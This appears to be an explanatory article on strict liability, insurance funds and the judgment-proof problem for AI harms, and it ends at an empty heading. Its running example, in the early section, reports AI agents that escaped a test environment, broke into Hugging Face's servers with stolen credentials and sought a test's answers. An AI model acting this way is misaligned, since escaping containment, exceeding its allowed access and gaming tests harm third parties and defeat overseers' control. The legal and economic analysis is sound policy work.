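# Strict liability insurance and public-private insurance funds for AI harms

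## What a strict liability insurance fund is

A strict liability insurance fund is a pool of money that pays for harm AI systems do to other people. Strict liability means whoever develops or runs the system owes compensation for the harm, whether or not they were careless. The companies that create the risk pay into the pool in advance, and in a public-private fund the state also contributes. Lawyers and economists have proposed such funds because an AI developer may one day cause more harm than it or any insurer could pay for.

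### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts more than a million AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which was testing how well its models could attack computers and had disabled their safeguards. According to Mondaq's *When AI Becomes The Hacker*, the models exploited an unknown flaw in the software around their closed test environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems with stolen credentials. They were looking for the answers to the test, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said they had acted without malicious intent. Hugging Face, the main victim, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but no evidence of tampering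 with the models that the public uses. The agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Hugging Face chose not to sue OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CNN that a firm of about 200 people had neither the means nor the wish for long court battles with the largest AI developers, according to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), a Russian account of the interview. He instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for developers and researchers building defences (Jacobs, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*). An advocacy group sued in September, seeking an injunction against further intrusions (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says the suit is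 without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Neither demand would cover Hugging Face's own clean-up costs, though these are small enough for the company to absorb.

Now suppose the damage had been a thousand times larger, so that a clean-up costing $10 million (an invented figure) cost $10 billion instead. Damage on that scale is easy to imagine. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil imagines the same escape with critical infrastructure as the target. Who would have had to pay for the damage?

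The victims would first have had to show that OpenAI was liable. If they had succeeded, OpenAI's insurers would have paid up to their policy limits, which are low. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, Munich Re, which sells cover for errors by AI models, offers at most $50 million. That is 0.5% of the loss. OpenAI would then have paid from its own assets. The same article says the largest developers can afford many liabilities, but a major incident could exceed even their resources. A developer worth $1 billion would have gone bankrupt after paying a tenth of the loss. The victims would have borne whatever remained unless a government decided afterwards to help them.

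### Strict liability and negligence

Most everyday accidents fall under negligence, the rule that people owe compensation only for harm caused by their failure to take reasonable care. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message has to pay for the injury, but if the driver was driving carefully and the cyclist swerved, the cyclist bears the loss.

Under strict liability, a person who causes harm must pay for it even if they were careful. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite must pay a passer-by hit by the rubble, and the owner of a pet tiger must pay for a bite, however good the fence was. According to an essay in the magazine Noema, strict liability covers only foreseeable harm that arises from whatever makes the activity dangerous, so the tiger's owner would not be strictly liable to a guest who slipped on the garden path.

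Tiger owners are strictly liable for the harm their animals cause, while drivers are generally liable only if they were careless. *Foom Liability*, an essay about runaway AI, offers a practical reason for the difference, which is that outsiders know enough about driving to judge whether someone did it carefully, but not enough about keeping tigers. Strict liability also rewards precautions that no judge would think to ask for. The owner pays for a bite even if they were careful, so anything that makes a bite less likely, including giving up the tiger, saves them money.

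The breach at Hugging Face shows how much the choice of liability rule can matter. Weil points out that if a human employee of OpenAI had broken in to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have had to pay even if it had hired, trained and instructed that employee with care. No such rule exists for AI agents, so the victim has to prove that the company or its staff were negligent. Writing within days of OpenAI's admission, Weil doubted that this would be easy, because OpenAI had trained its models not to behave this way, had isolated the test environment, and had a legitimate purpose for relaxing the safeguards. Mondaq's article leans towards a finding of negligence, arguing that disabling the safeguards and then running the models in a leaky environment "begins to look like a failure to exercise reasonable care".

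The case for negligence has grown stronger since. In August, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. But that news came from a technical report that OpenAI itself released. A victim who has to prove negligence depends on evidence that the defendant holds, and the next defendant may be less forthcoming. Under strict liability, the victim would need to show only that OpenAI's agents did the damage.

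A California law stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, Lotz notes. A victim who sues for negligence still has to prove that the defendant was negligent. The argument that the AI acted on its own also influences discussion outside court. A United States Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries into the incident. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) objects that talk of "rogue agents" in and around those inquiries draws attention away from what the company's managers decided.

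### Insurance, layers and funds

When a company is liable for harm, insurance helps ensure that there is money to pay what it owes. Liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes to others, while first-party insurance pays the policyholder's own losses. Many motorists carry both. If a driver causes a crash with a cyclist, the liability part of the driver's policy pays the cyclist's hospital bill and the first-party part pays to repair the car. In the July breach, OpenAI would have needed to buy the liability policy, and Hugging Face the first-party policy. If first-party insurance is the only cover, a bystander such as Hugging Face has to pay the premiums to protect itself against another company's experiment.

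The premium is the price of the cover, and the limit is the most the insurer will pay. No insurer offers a $10 billion limit to one AI developer, so anyone who wants that much cover has to stack several payers. Each payer takes a layer, which is the part of the loss between two set amounts. The stack below is invented, but its general structure is similar to that of many proposals.

| Who pays | Layer | Loss of $10 million | Loss of $500 million | Loss of $10 billion |
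|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own liability insurer | First $50 million | $10 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| A mutual of AI developers | $50 million to $1 billion | – | $450 million | $950 million |
| A public-private insurance fund | $1 billion to $3 billion | – | – | $2 billion |
| The state, as public backstop | Above $3 billion | – | – | $7 billion |

A mutual is an insurer owned by the firms it insures, such as a fire insurer owned by the farmers of a district. When one farmer's barn burns down, the others help pay for it, so they have some reason to care how he stores his hay. Owners of American nuclear reactors share their accident losses in a similar way.

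An insurance fund collects contributions from those who create a risk and uses them to pay damages that some party legally owes. Some professions run one for their own mistakes. For example, every lawyer may pay into a fund that compensates clients whose lawyer missed a deadline. A compensation fund also pays victims from a pool, but nobody has to be liable. Many governments run one for victims of violent crime, who can collect even if the police never find the attacker. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* suggests a compensation fund for AI harms, funded at least partly by industry, to cover claims that victims would have great difficulty winning in court.

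The public backstop at the bottom of the table is a state's promise to pay whatever exceeds the private layers. The Hindustan Times article reports that some people in the industry have already asked the United States government for one. In the $10 billion column, the backstop pays 70 percent of the loss, in addition to whatever the state has put into the fund.

Reinsurance, which is insurance that insurers buy against their own large losses, may back any of the private layers. A company that insures every house in one valley can cover a kitchen fire, but a flood would bring claims from all the houses at once, so the company pays a reinsurer to cover part of the flood losses. AI poses the same problem if thousands of businesses use one model and that model has a fault. Losses that hit many policyholders at once because they share a cause are called correlated losses, and selling policies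 to more customers does little to spread the risk when all those customers use the same model.

### Paying victims and making developers careful

In every column of the table, victims receive full compensation and the developer pays nothing on the day of the accident. Whether the developer has a reason to prevent the accident therefore depends on whether being careful would have reduced what it paid beforehand.

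Liability compensates victims, and it makes people who take risks more careful because they expect to pay for the harm they cause. A policy can do one without the other. A heavy fine that goes to the treasury may make a company more careful, but its victims get nothing. A fund can compensate victims while giving companies little reason to be careful.

Suppose a developer's agents have a 2 in 100 chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss. Better containment of its tests would cost $40 million a year and cut the chance to 1 in 100. The expected harm (the chance multiplied by the loss) is $200 million a year without the containment and $100 million with it, so the containment is worth buying. If the developer is strictly liable and can pay the whole $10 billion, buying it is also in the developer's financial interest, because its expected annual cost falls from $200 million to $140 million,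 including the price of the containment.

If a fund covers the whole loss and charges every developer a flat $200 million a year, victims will receive the full $10 billion after an accident. But the developer will pay $200 million a year without the containment and $240 million with it. A developer that looks only at its costs will skip the containment, leaving an accident twice as likely as it would have been. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else bears the loss and either cannot see how careful they are or does not adjust the charge to reflect it.

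In theory, the remedy is a risk-priced contribution, which rises and falls with each payer's expected harm. Car insurers do the same when they raise a driver's premium after a string of crashes. If the fund charges a developer $200 million without the containment and $100 million with it, the developer's total yearly costs are $200 million and $140 million, the same as under full liability. Trout (2024) proposes a government programme on this principle. Developers would have to join, the government would cover the losses that private insurers cannot, and fees would be based on risk estimates from a survey of experts, including the developers themselves.

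The scheme then depends on whether the fund can tell the two developers apart. In July 2026 it would have had to learn that OpenAI was switching off safeguards for a test, judge how well the test environment would contain the agents, and change the price before they got out. The fund would also have few or no past catastrophic AI losses to base its prices on, whereas car insurers have millions of crashes.

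Proposals differ in how far they go beyond liability itself. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), a report on the United States, recommends strict liability for a subset of AI harms, together with some compulsory insurance. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* (2021), the law-and-economics scholar Mitja Kovac proposes a European or even worldwide fund, financed jointly by industry and states, to pay for catastrophic harm from AI. He worries that companies are judgment-proof, meaning that they could not pay in full for the harm they may cause and so have too little reason to prevent it. His fund and the smaller arrangements should be judged on whether they restore developers' incentive to take care. A big enough fund would pay the victims, but it is much less clear that it would restore that incentive.

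## Why liability fails when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay

A company cannot lose more than it has, so liability beyond its assets gives it no additional reason to be careful. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause a $100,000 accident. He would lose everything whether the accident cost $30,000 or $100,000, so the other $70,000 does not make him more careful. Shavell's other example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

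### Shavell's model

The model is easiest to follow for a developer that looks only at its average costs and does not mind risk. Let x be what it spends on care in a year, p(x) the chance of an accident in that year, L the harm the accident would do and A the developer's assets. The chance falls as spending rises, though each further dollar buys a smaller reduction than the last. Society would want the developer to choose the x that minimises

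x + p(x) · L

which is the cost of care plus the expected harm. A strictly liable developer minimises

x + p(x) · min(L, A)

where min(L, A) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If the developer owns at least as much as the harm it might do, the two sums are identical and self-interest leads it to the right amount of care. If it owns less, it stops too early.

Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets and a system that could do $100 billion of harm. A precaution costing $200 million a year would cut the yearly chance of that harm from 1% to 0.5%. These figures and any calculations based on them are illustrative.

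| Yearly cost | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The precaution itself | – | $200 million |
| Expected harm to victims | $1 billion | $500 million |
| **Total for society** | **$1 billion** | **$700 million** |
| Expected damages the developer pays | $200 million | $100 million |
| **Total for the developer** | **$200 million** | **$300 million** |

The precaution prevents $500 million a year in expected harm, well over its price, but it saves the developer only $100 million, so the developer doesn't buy it. Buying it would make financial sense only for a developer with more than $40 billion in assets. If a developer can choose any level of spending on precautions and its assets are a fifth of the harm, it will stop when another dollar would still prevent five dollars of expected harm.

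A second problem, which Shavell treats separately, is that the developer may run a system that nobody should run. Suppose the system earns $400 million a year. Because the developer expects to pay only $200 million in damages, it runs the system. But the system costs society at least $700 million a year even with the precaution in place, so it does more harm than good.

Such a developer also won't buy insurance voluntarily. At a fair price, insuring the whole $100 billion would cost $1 billion a year without the precaution, and four-fifths of that premium would cover losses that the developer would never have borne. Shavell shows that an injurer in this position buys no insurance unless he is averse to risk and his assets exceed a certain level.

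### Where the model bends

Negligence is less prone to this problem than strict liability, which is a difficulty for those who favor strict liability because AI might do enormous harm. Under negligence, a developer that takes proper care owes nothing. Suppose a court would count the $200 million precaution as proper care. A developer with $20 billion could spend $200 million on the precaution and avoid liability. Without the precaution, it would expect to pay 1% of $20 billion in damages, which is also $200 million. Buying the precaution therefore saves a developer money once it has slightly more than $20 billion, half of what it would need under strict liability.

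That advantage depends on the court knowing which precaution the developer should have taken. A developer that takes the precaution also pays nothing towards the $500 million of expected harm that remains, so it may still run systems that are not worth running. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* adds that the ranking can reverse when care costs money, as it usually does for a company. Victims cannot collect money already spent on care, which makes care slightly cheaper for a developer that might go bankrupt anyway. In this example, the effect is worth about $1 million a year, far too little to change the developer's decision.

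A more serious complication for AI is that a judgment-proof party's incentives depend largely on what its precautions do (Dari Mattiacci 2003). Suppose the developer could spend the $200 million on a shutdown system that halves the damage, from $100 billion to $50 billion, instead of on making the accident less likely. Society would again save $500 million a year, but the developer would save nothing, because it loses its $20 billion in both cases. Liability would therefore give it some reason to keep its agents from escaping, but no reason to limit what they could do after they escaped. The Noema essay similarly argues that if a system kills a million people, the deaths beyond those that bankrupt the company don't affect its finances.

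Fear of ruin can instead lead people to take more care. *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion* (Friehe, 2007) shows that some people who could not pay in full will spend more on care than some who could. This effect probably matters less for a large company, whose shareholders can spread their money over many firms, than for a founder whose fortune is all in one. Shavell (2005) also modelled individuals, though he expected many of his conclusions to hold for firms.

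### Kovac's argument

Kovac applies Shavell's idea to AI and bases his argument for a fund on it. His 2021 article and his 2024 book chapter, *Key Regulatory Principles and Current Regulatory Approaches*, set out the argument in roughly the following steps.

1. Tort law, the law of compensation for harm, is supposed to deter injurers and to compensate victims.
2. An AI system that learns for itself may develop in ways its designers did not intend, and people may use it in ways its designers did not expect.
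3. Courts generally award compensation only for foreseeable injuries.
4. Those behind the system may therefore be unable to pay for the harm, or may escape having to pay at all.
5. They will then take too few precautions, and victims will bear the cost.
6. Lawmakers should therefore intervene before the harm happens, through safety regulation.

In Shavell's account, the developer is bankrupt after the accident, whereas in Kovac's it may be solvent but expect a court to excuse it because nobody could have predicted what the AI did. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose distinguishing these cases, since economists had used "judgment-proof injurer" and "disappearing defendant" as synonyms.

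A low chance of being held liable can weaken a developer's incentive to take care as much as a lack of assets does. If a developer has $100 billion, enough to pay for all the harm, but only a one-in-five chance of being liable after an accident, the precaution saves it a fifth of $500 million, or $100 million. That is the same amount it saved the developer with $20 billion. But the two problems need different remedies. Requiring developers to hold more assets doesn't help a victim whose claim fails, and neither does liability insurance, because the insurer pays only what the policyholder owes. Even under strict liability, a claim can fail if the rule covers only foreseeable harm.

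The size of that gap depends on the third step, which is the weakest. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* agrees with Kovac that existing law is badly suited to harms that nobody could foresee, and that some AI harms are of this kind. An essay presented by Oxford Law Blogs (2025) disagrees about generative AI, arguing that negligence and product liability are robust enough to adapt. Courts usually ask whether a developer could foresee the general kind of harm, and seldom require that it foresaw every step leading there. After July 2026, a developer would struggle to claim that it could not foresee its agents breaking out of a test and into someone else's servers. Kovac's argument is stronger for kinds of harm that have not happened yet, which probably include the worst ones.

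### Should the AI itself be liable?

In the 2021 article, the people and companies working with AI are judgment-proof, whereas the 2024 chapter applies the term to the generative AI agent itself, which cannot compensate victims and may have no incentive to take care. An agent's inability to pay matters only if the law holds the agent itself liable, which raises the question of legal personality.

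A legal person is anything that can own property, owe debts and appear in court, such as a company. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider whether the most sophisticated robots should one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Kovac opposes creating this status and would keep AI within existing legal categories.

Shavell's model shows why such a status could make matters worse. Suppose the developer with $20 billion could turn its system into an electronic person, give it $10 million and bear no further liability. The precaution would then save $50,000 a year instead of $100 million. Software has no savings or career to protect, so the threat of losing $10 million would influence it only if someone had designed it to respond to that threat. Companies have long used ordinary legal persons to limit their liability. In the New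 York case *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), an injured pedestrian sued a taxi business split into ten companies, each owning two cabs and carrying only the minimum insurance.

Treating an AI system as a legal person, or "electronic person", would give the victim one defendant to sue when a developer, a deployer and a software supplier all contributed to an accident. The law could require the electronic person to hold substantial assets or insurance, as it does for some companies. This would do no harm if the developer also remained liable. But the incentive to take care would then come from the risk to the developer's own money, and the electronic person would mainly make it easier for the victim to sue.

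### The remedies

Economists have proposed many ways around the judgment-proof problem, and most of them appear in Shavell's original article. Applied to AI, they look like this:

- **Compulsory liability insurance.** The premium makes the developer pay for the expected harm in advance. Whether it also makes the developer careful depends on what the insurer can observe.
- **A ban on liability insurance.** This keeps the developer's own assets at risk. The Soviet Union barred such insurance, apparently because it feared that cover would weaken deterrence.
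- **Minimum assets.** A developer that could not pay for an accident may not run the system. But a $100 billion requirement would also exclude firms that could easily afford the $500 million of expected harm that remains each year after the precaution.
- **Vicarious liability.** Someone else pays for what the injurer did, as employers pay for their employees. It reduces risk if that party has money and can control the injurer.
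- **Piercing the corporate veil.** Courts make shareholders, such as a parent company, pay the debts of the firm they own. This would defeat a developer that moved its riskiest work into a small subsidiary.
- **Safety regulation.** The developer must take the precaution before it may run the system, whatever its assets.
- **Criminal liability.** Prison can frighten a manager whose company is worth nothing, although it is an expensive punishment for society to impose.
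- **A publicly financed insurance fund.** The fund pays victims whom the injurer cannot pay. New Jersey has had one for victims of road accidents.

Kovac's European or worldwide fund resembles the New Jersey one but would be much larger. Shavell brings in a public fund only to compensate victims, not as a remedy for careless injurers. A fund that is also meant to make developers careful would need to set their contributions according to risk.

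Kovac's article concludes that the debate about controlling hazardous activities is ultimately about efficient safety regulation before harm occurs, so his argument does not depend on the fund. His 2020 book, *Judgement-Proof Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, has the same emphasis, according to its publisher. A later chapter, *Towards an Optimal Regulator* (2024), recommends improvements to the European Union's AI Act that aim to deter hazards without discouraging innovation.

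In the running example, regulation looks attractive because a rule requiring the $200 million precaution works equally well on a developer with $20 billion and one with nothing. Shavell sees two limits to it. The regulator has to know which precaution to require, and a developer that follows the rules still pays nothing for the harm that remains. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues for liability against three authors who would let it fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil thinks liability deals directly with the central problem of frontier AI, whereas Kovac thinks it fails in the cases that matter most. Both could be right if liability works up to some level of harm and regulation has to take over above it. That level depends on how much developers could pay.

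### Are the largest developers judgment-proof?

The largest developers have become very rich since Kovac wrote in 2021. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in March and was seeking funding in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (Reuters, 2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had annualised revenue above $65 billion by the end of July, according to *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026).

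The running example no longer applies to the leading developers at these valuations. An owner with $1.4 trillion at stake would lose the full $100 billion in an accident, so they would gain from buying the $200 million precaution. Investors would presumably pull out after such an accident, but if OpenAI lost 90% of that valuation, it would still be worth $140 billion.

A high valuation doesn't guarantee that a developer can pay victims, because it reflects profits that investors hope for, and victims cannot collect those if customers leave or a government shuts the models down. Revenue is also a poor measure of what a developer can pay, since much of it is spent on computers and staff. This matters less for deterrence, because shareholders lose money when their shares collapse, even if victims receive little. The threat of liability could therefore make OpenAI careful about a $100 billion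 accident without guaranteeing that victims would be compensated.

The judgment-proof problem thus mostly arises in other cases. A start-up worth $1 billion that runs a dangerous model would save only $5 million a year from the precaution in the example. A business that deploys someone else's model may have even less to lose. A rich company can put risky work in a subsidiary or buy it from a small supplier, and large firms in other industries have done both. Some harms would also exceed even $1.4 trillion.

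### When nobody is left to pay

Extinction is the extreme case, because no developer could pay for it and no victims or courts would remain. Trout calls this an "extreme judgment-proof problem" because the threat of having to pay afterwards would not deter developers. The same holds for catastrophes that leave survivors but destroy the companies and courts that compensation requires.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil thinks that most of the expected harm from AI lies in scenarios where the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. He proposes making developers pay for that risk earlier, through punitive damages when something smaller goes wrong. Courts already award punitive damages on top of compensation, partly because compensation alone would deter too little. *Foom Liability* suggests them for harms that often escape liability.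 Weil would use them for "near misses", accidents small enough to compensate but related to a catastrophe that nobody could pay for. According to his *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for developers to expect to pay damages roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause.

Suppose that each year an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of damage, far more than anyone could pay. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. Suppose the system also has a 1 in 10 chance each year of a near miss that does $50 million of damage. If the court adds $10 billion to the compensation for each near miss, the developer expects to pay an extra $1 billion a year. That equals the expected harm of the catastrophe, so the developer has the right incentive to prevent the catastrophe even though it will never pay for one.

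Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* limits the extra damages for near misses to harms correlated with uninsurable ones. In a reply to readers of that essay, he puts heavy weight on whether preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. A chatbot's libel of a politician would probably not qualify, because filtering names does nothing to stop an AI from escaping human control. The Hugging Face breach looks like a much better candidate, because the clean-up was affordable and the obvious precaution, keeping agents inside their test environment, would also help prevent a far more dangerous escape.

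Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that the proposal fails if a catastrophe is unlikely to give any warning. He also recognizes that developers could eliminate near misses while leaving a catastrophe about as likely as before. For example, a company could train its models to avoid small, visible break-ins without learning whether they would attempt a large one. Weil tries to prevent this by giving weight to the link between the risk of near misses and the risk of catastrophe, but somebody has to estimate that link, and he hopes technical safety researchers will help.

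The punitive damages can also be too large to pay. If near misses happen once in 100 years instead of once in 10, each award must be $100 billion, and a developer with $20 billion again faces only a fifth of the proper penalty. Extinction would require far larger awards. With eight billion people, a value of $10 million per life and a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year, the expected harm is $8 trillion a year. Even with a near miss every ten years, each award would have to be $80 trillion, which is more than half of the world's annual economic output. Weil's approach can therefore make a developer take extinction more seriously, but it cannot make the developer bear close to the full expected cost.

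This may be why he does not rely on punitive damages alone. Harvard College (2026) announced a February talk in which he would combine them with strict liability and with insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. American constitutional law also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable, and the award in the example is 200 times.

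Liability also depends on someone suing, and Hugging Face chose not to. A possible $10 billion award would have given it a much stronger reason to sue, but it would also have given OpenAI a strong reason to settle quietly or, if OpenAI had discovered the breach first, to say nothing.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) instead proposes his government programme, which charges developers risk-based fees before anything goes wrong. Trout argues that the programme makes better use of what developers privately know, because its survey method rewards honest answers. A court hearing a case about a near miss would depend on what the two sides chose to present. He also thinks a fee would show developers more clearly which risks to reduce, while a developer facing punitive damages has to guess what a future court will hold against it. The fee also works without a near miss. But setting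 it still requires an estimate of how likely the catastrophe is, and experts surveyed about an event that has never happened may answer honestly and still be badly wrong.

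## Who would be strictly liable, and for which harms

An insurance fund pays only what somebody owes, so a legislature has to write the liability rule before anyone can price the fund. The rule must settle which events create liability, who is liable, which defences they may raise and whether their liability is capped. These choices determine what an insurer would sell. For example, covering one developer for accidents above $1 billion is a different product from covering 1,000 businesses for damage their AI agents cause.

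### Three proposals

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) borrows its liability rule from the nuclear power industry. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, would be liable to third parties for harm from "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Liability would be strict, capped, and limited to the developer. A developer could still argue that the claimant wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit the damage, but having been careful would not be a defense.

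The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (July 2026) is a model bill that any American state could adopt, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The bill declares the development, training and release of frontier models "abnormally dangerous", the legal category that covers blasting with dynamite. A developer would owe compensation for catastrophic harm without proof of carelessness or a defect. Harm is catastrophic if it includes at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure such as the power grid. The bill applies only to companies that have used more than about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model, which excludes nearly all but the largest developers.

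The Institute for Law & AI, a research group then called the Legal Priorities Project, listed specific harms in an early statement to the United States Senate. According to an Effective Altruism Forum essay, *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should…*, the institute recommended strict liability for developers and deployers when their technology is used to attack critical infrastructure or in certain high-risk weapons, and for malicious use of stolen or openly released models. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024), written partly by people who work at the institute, proposes tightening the law for AI agents and cyberattacks, and perhaps relaxing it for self-driving cars that prove safer than human drivers.

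| | Trout | Future of Life Institute | Institute for Law & AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A catastrophe, or an event that easily could have become one | Deaths, injuries, property damage or disruption above a threshold | Listed harms, such as attacks on critical infrastructure |
| Who is strictly liable | The developer, and nobody else is liable at all | Every frontier developer that helped build the model | Developers and deployers |
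| Limit on damages | A cap | None | Punitive damages on top, for uninsurable risks |
| Insurance | Compulsory | No requirement | Compulsory for some uses |

### What triggers the debt

Whether Hugging Face would have had to prove negligence after its breach depends on what triggers strict liability. A $10 million clean-up is far below the Future of Life Institute's thresholds, so Hugging Face would still have had to prove negligence under them. Under Trout's rule it could probably have collected without that proof, because agents that break out of a test and into another company's servers could easily have done far worse. Covering such near misses would also give insurers some claims to learn from before the first catastrophe. But parties would probably litigate whether an incident "easily could have" been worse. OpenAI, for example, would have argued that its agents were only trying to get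 the answers to a test.

Thresholds are clearer, but they make liability change abruptly. With a $1 billion threshold for property damage, victims of an accident that does $900 million of property damage and no other harm have to prove that the developer was careless, while a developer whose accident does $1.1 billion owes full damages even if it was careful. This does little more to deter a small start-up. If the start-up is worth $1 billion, any property loss large enough to trigger strict liability is also more than it can pay.

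Deaths and injuries from all of one developer's models over 12 months also add up towards the thresholds. A hundred deaths in unrelated incidents would therefore qualify as a catastrophe. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* counts a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance, so the provision could matter even if no single disaster happens. If someone dies in January, their family and the developer's insurer might not know until December whether strict liability applies.

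### Why the developer alone

The main argument for holding developers liable is that they can prevent harm at the lowest cost. Suppose a developer sells an agent to 1,000 businesses. The developer could build better containment into the agent for $200 million, or each business could add its own for $1 million, for a total of $1 billion. The businesses' containment would probably also work less well, because they cannot retrain the model or see how it performed in tests. The Future of Life Institute (2026) notes in a companion bill that frontier developers have practically exclusive access to design choices, training data, evaluation results and control mechanisms. Trout cites research finding that a system's operator can do less to prevent harm as the system becomes more autonomous.

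Trout's second argument is that if only the developer can owe damages, insurers can write a single policy and put much more money behind it. If all 1,000 businesses can owe damages and each buys $50 million of cover, one fault in the model could bring claims on every policy, and insurers would have to be ready to pay up to $50 billion. Exclusive liability also saves the cost of 1,000 lawsuits about who was to blame.

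The objection to making only the developer liable is that deployers lose a reason to be careful. Suppose a hospital gives an agent access to all its systems, although restricting that access would cost $1 million a year and prevent $5 million a year in expected harm to outsiders. The hospital would save nothing by restricting the agent. The developer would save $5 million a year, so it could make the restriction a condition of sale or offer a discount for it. That works if the model runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can see what access the agent has, but works badly if the hospital runs its own copy.

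This objection is somewhat weaker against Trout's rule, which covers only Critical AI Occurrences. The hospital would remain liable for smaller accidents, and restrictions that prevent those often prevent large ones too. The law professor Anat Lior, quoted in Axios, thinks frontier developers should often bear primary responsibility, but that companies which host and deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

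The Future of Life Institute's bill is closer to Lior's view than its summary suggests. It exempts deployers from strict liability but leaves them liable under any other law, so victims could still sue a careless hospital for negligence. The hospital still has a reason to restrict its agent, but it also needs its own insurance, which again leaves insurers with 1,000 policies exposed to one fault. A legislature has to choose between Trout's larger policy and the extra care deployers would take.

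The bill also makes all the frontier developers behind a model jointly and severally liable, so a victim can collect the whole sum from any of them. Suppose one developer trains a model, a second frontier developer adds capabilities, and the result does $10 billion of harm. The victims collect everything from the first developer, which then seeks the second's share, say $3 billion. If the second has only $1 billion, the first has to cover the other $2 billion. A rich developer would therefore want to know whether the companies building on its models are careful and insured.

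### Contracts that move the debt

Developers can shift much of their strict liability to customers by contract unless the law stops them. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one of the largest providers now tells business customers that they are "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term cannot bind a bystander who never signed it. But if the contract also requires the customer to reimburse the developer, the developer can recover from the customer whatever it pays the bystander. This may bankrupt a small customer because of a fault it could not see or fix.

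The Future of Life Institute's bill voids such clauses by striking out any contract "requiring a person other than a frontier AI developer to indemnify" a frontier developer for liability under the act. To indemnify someone means to cover their losses, which is what a liability insurer promises to do. Read literally, the provision would therefore void the developer's own insurance policy, and probably its cover from a mutual as well. This is almost certainly unintended, since the institute's summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), presents the provision as protection for smaller firms against "predatory contracts". A state that wanted to combine this liability rule with an insurance fund would still need to add an exception for insurance.

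### Whether to cap the debt

Trout argues that capping a developer's liability would reduce victims' compensation very little, because the developer's assets already limit what it can pay. If the law sets the cap well above those assets and makes the developer insure up to it, victims can collect more than they could under unlimited liability without insurance. He adds that unlimited insurance cover would be unaffordable, and that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers scale back their activity without making them more careful.

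Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance each year of causing $400 billion of harm, and a $200 million precaution would halve that chance. Suppose also that the system earns $1.5 billion a year and its developer pays a fair price for insurance.

| Yearly cost to the developer | Cap of $200 billion | No cap |
|---|---|---|
| Without the precaution | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| With the precaution | $1.2 billion | $2.2 billion |
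| Result | Takes the precaution and runs the system | Shuts the system down |

The precaution is worth buying under either rule, so removing the cap only makes the developer shut the system down, because $2.2 billion is more than the system earns. The $2.2 billion is the system's real cost to society, so it should run only if people other than the developer gain more than $700 million a year from it. Trout thinks frontier AI may bring large benefits of this kind and wants to keep premiums affordable. If the benefits are smaller than that, the cap subsidizes a system that should be shut down.

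His point about assets is also weaker than it was in 2024. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking in September, a $200 billion cap would be far below what its shareholders stand to lose. Such a cap would reduce the threat of liability for the largest developers, though it would raise the amount victims could collect if a start-up caused the harm. A cap that rises with the developer's size would avoid this problem but would require much more insurance than anyone now sells. Under any cap, victims or the state must bear the losses above it.

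### American law in November 2026

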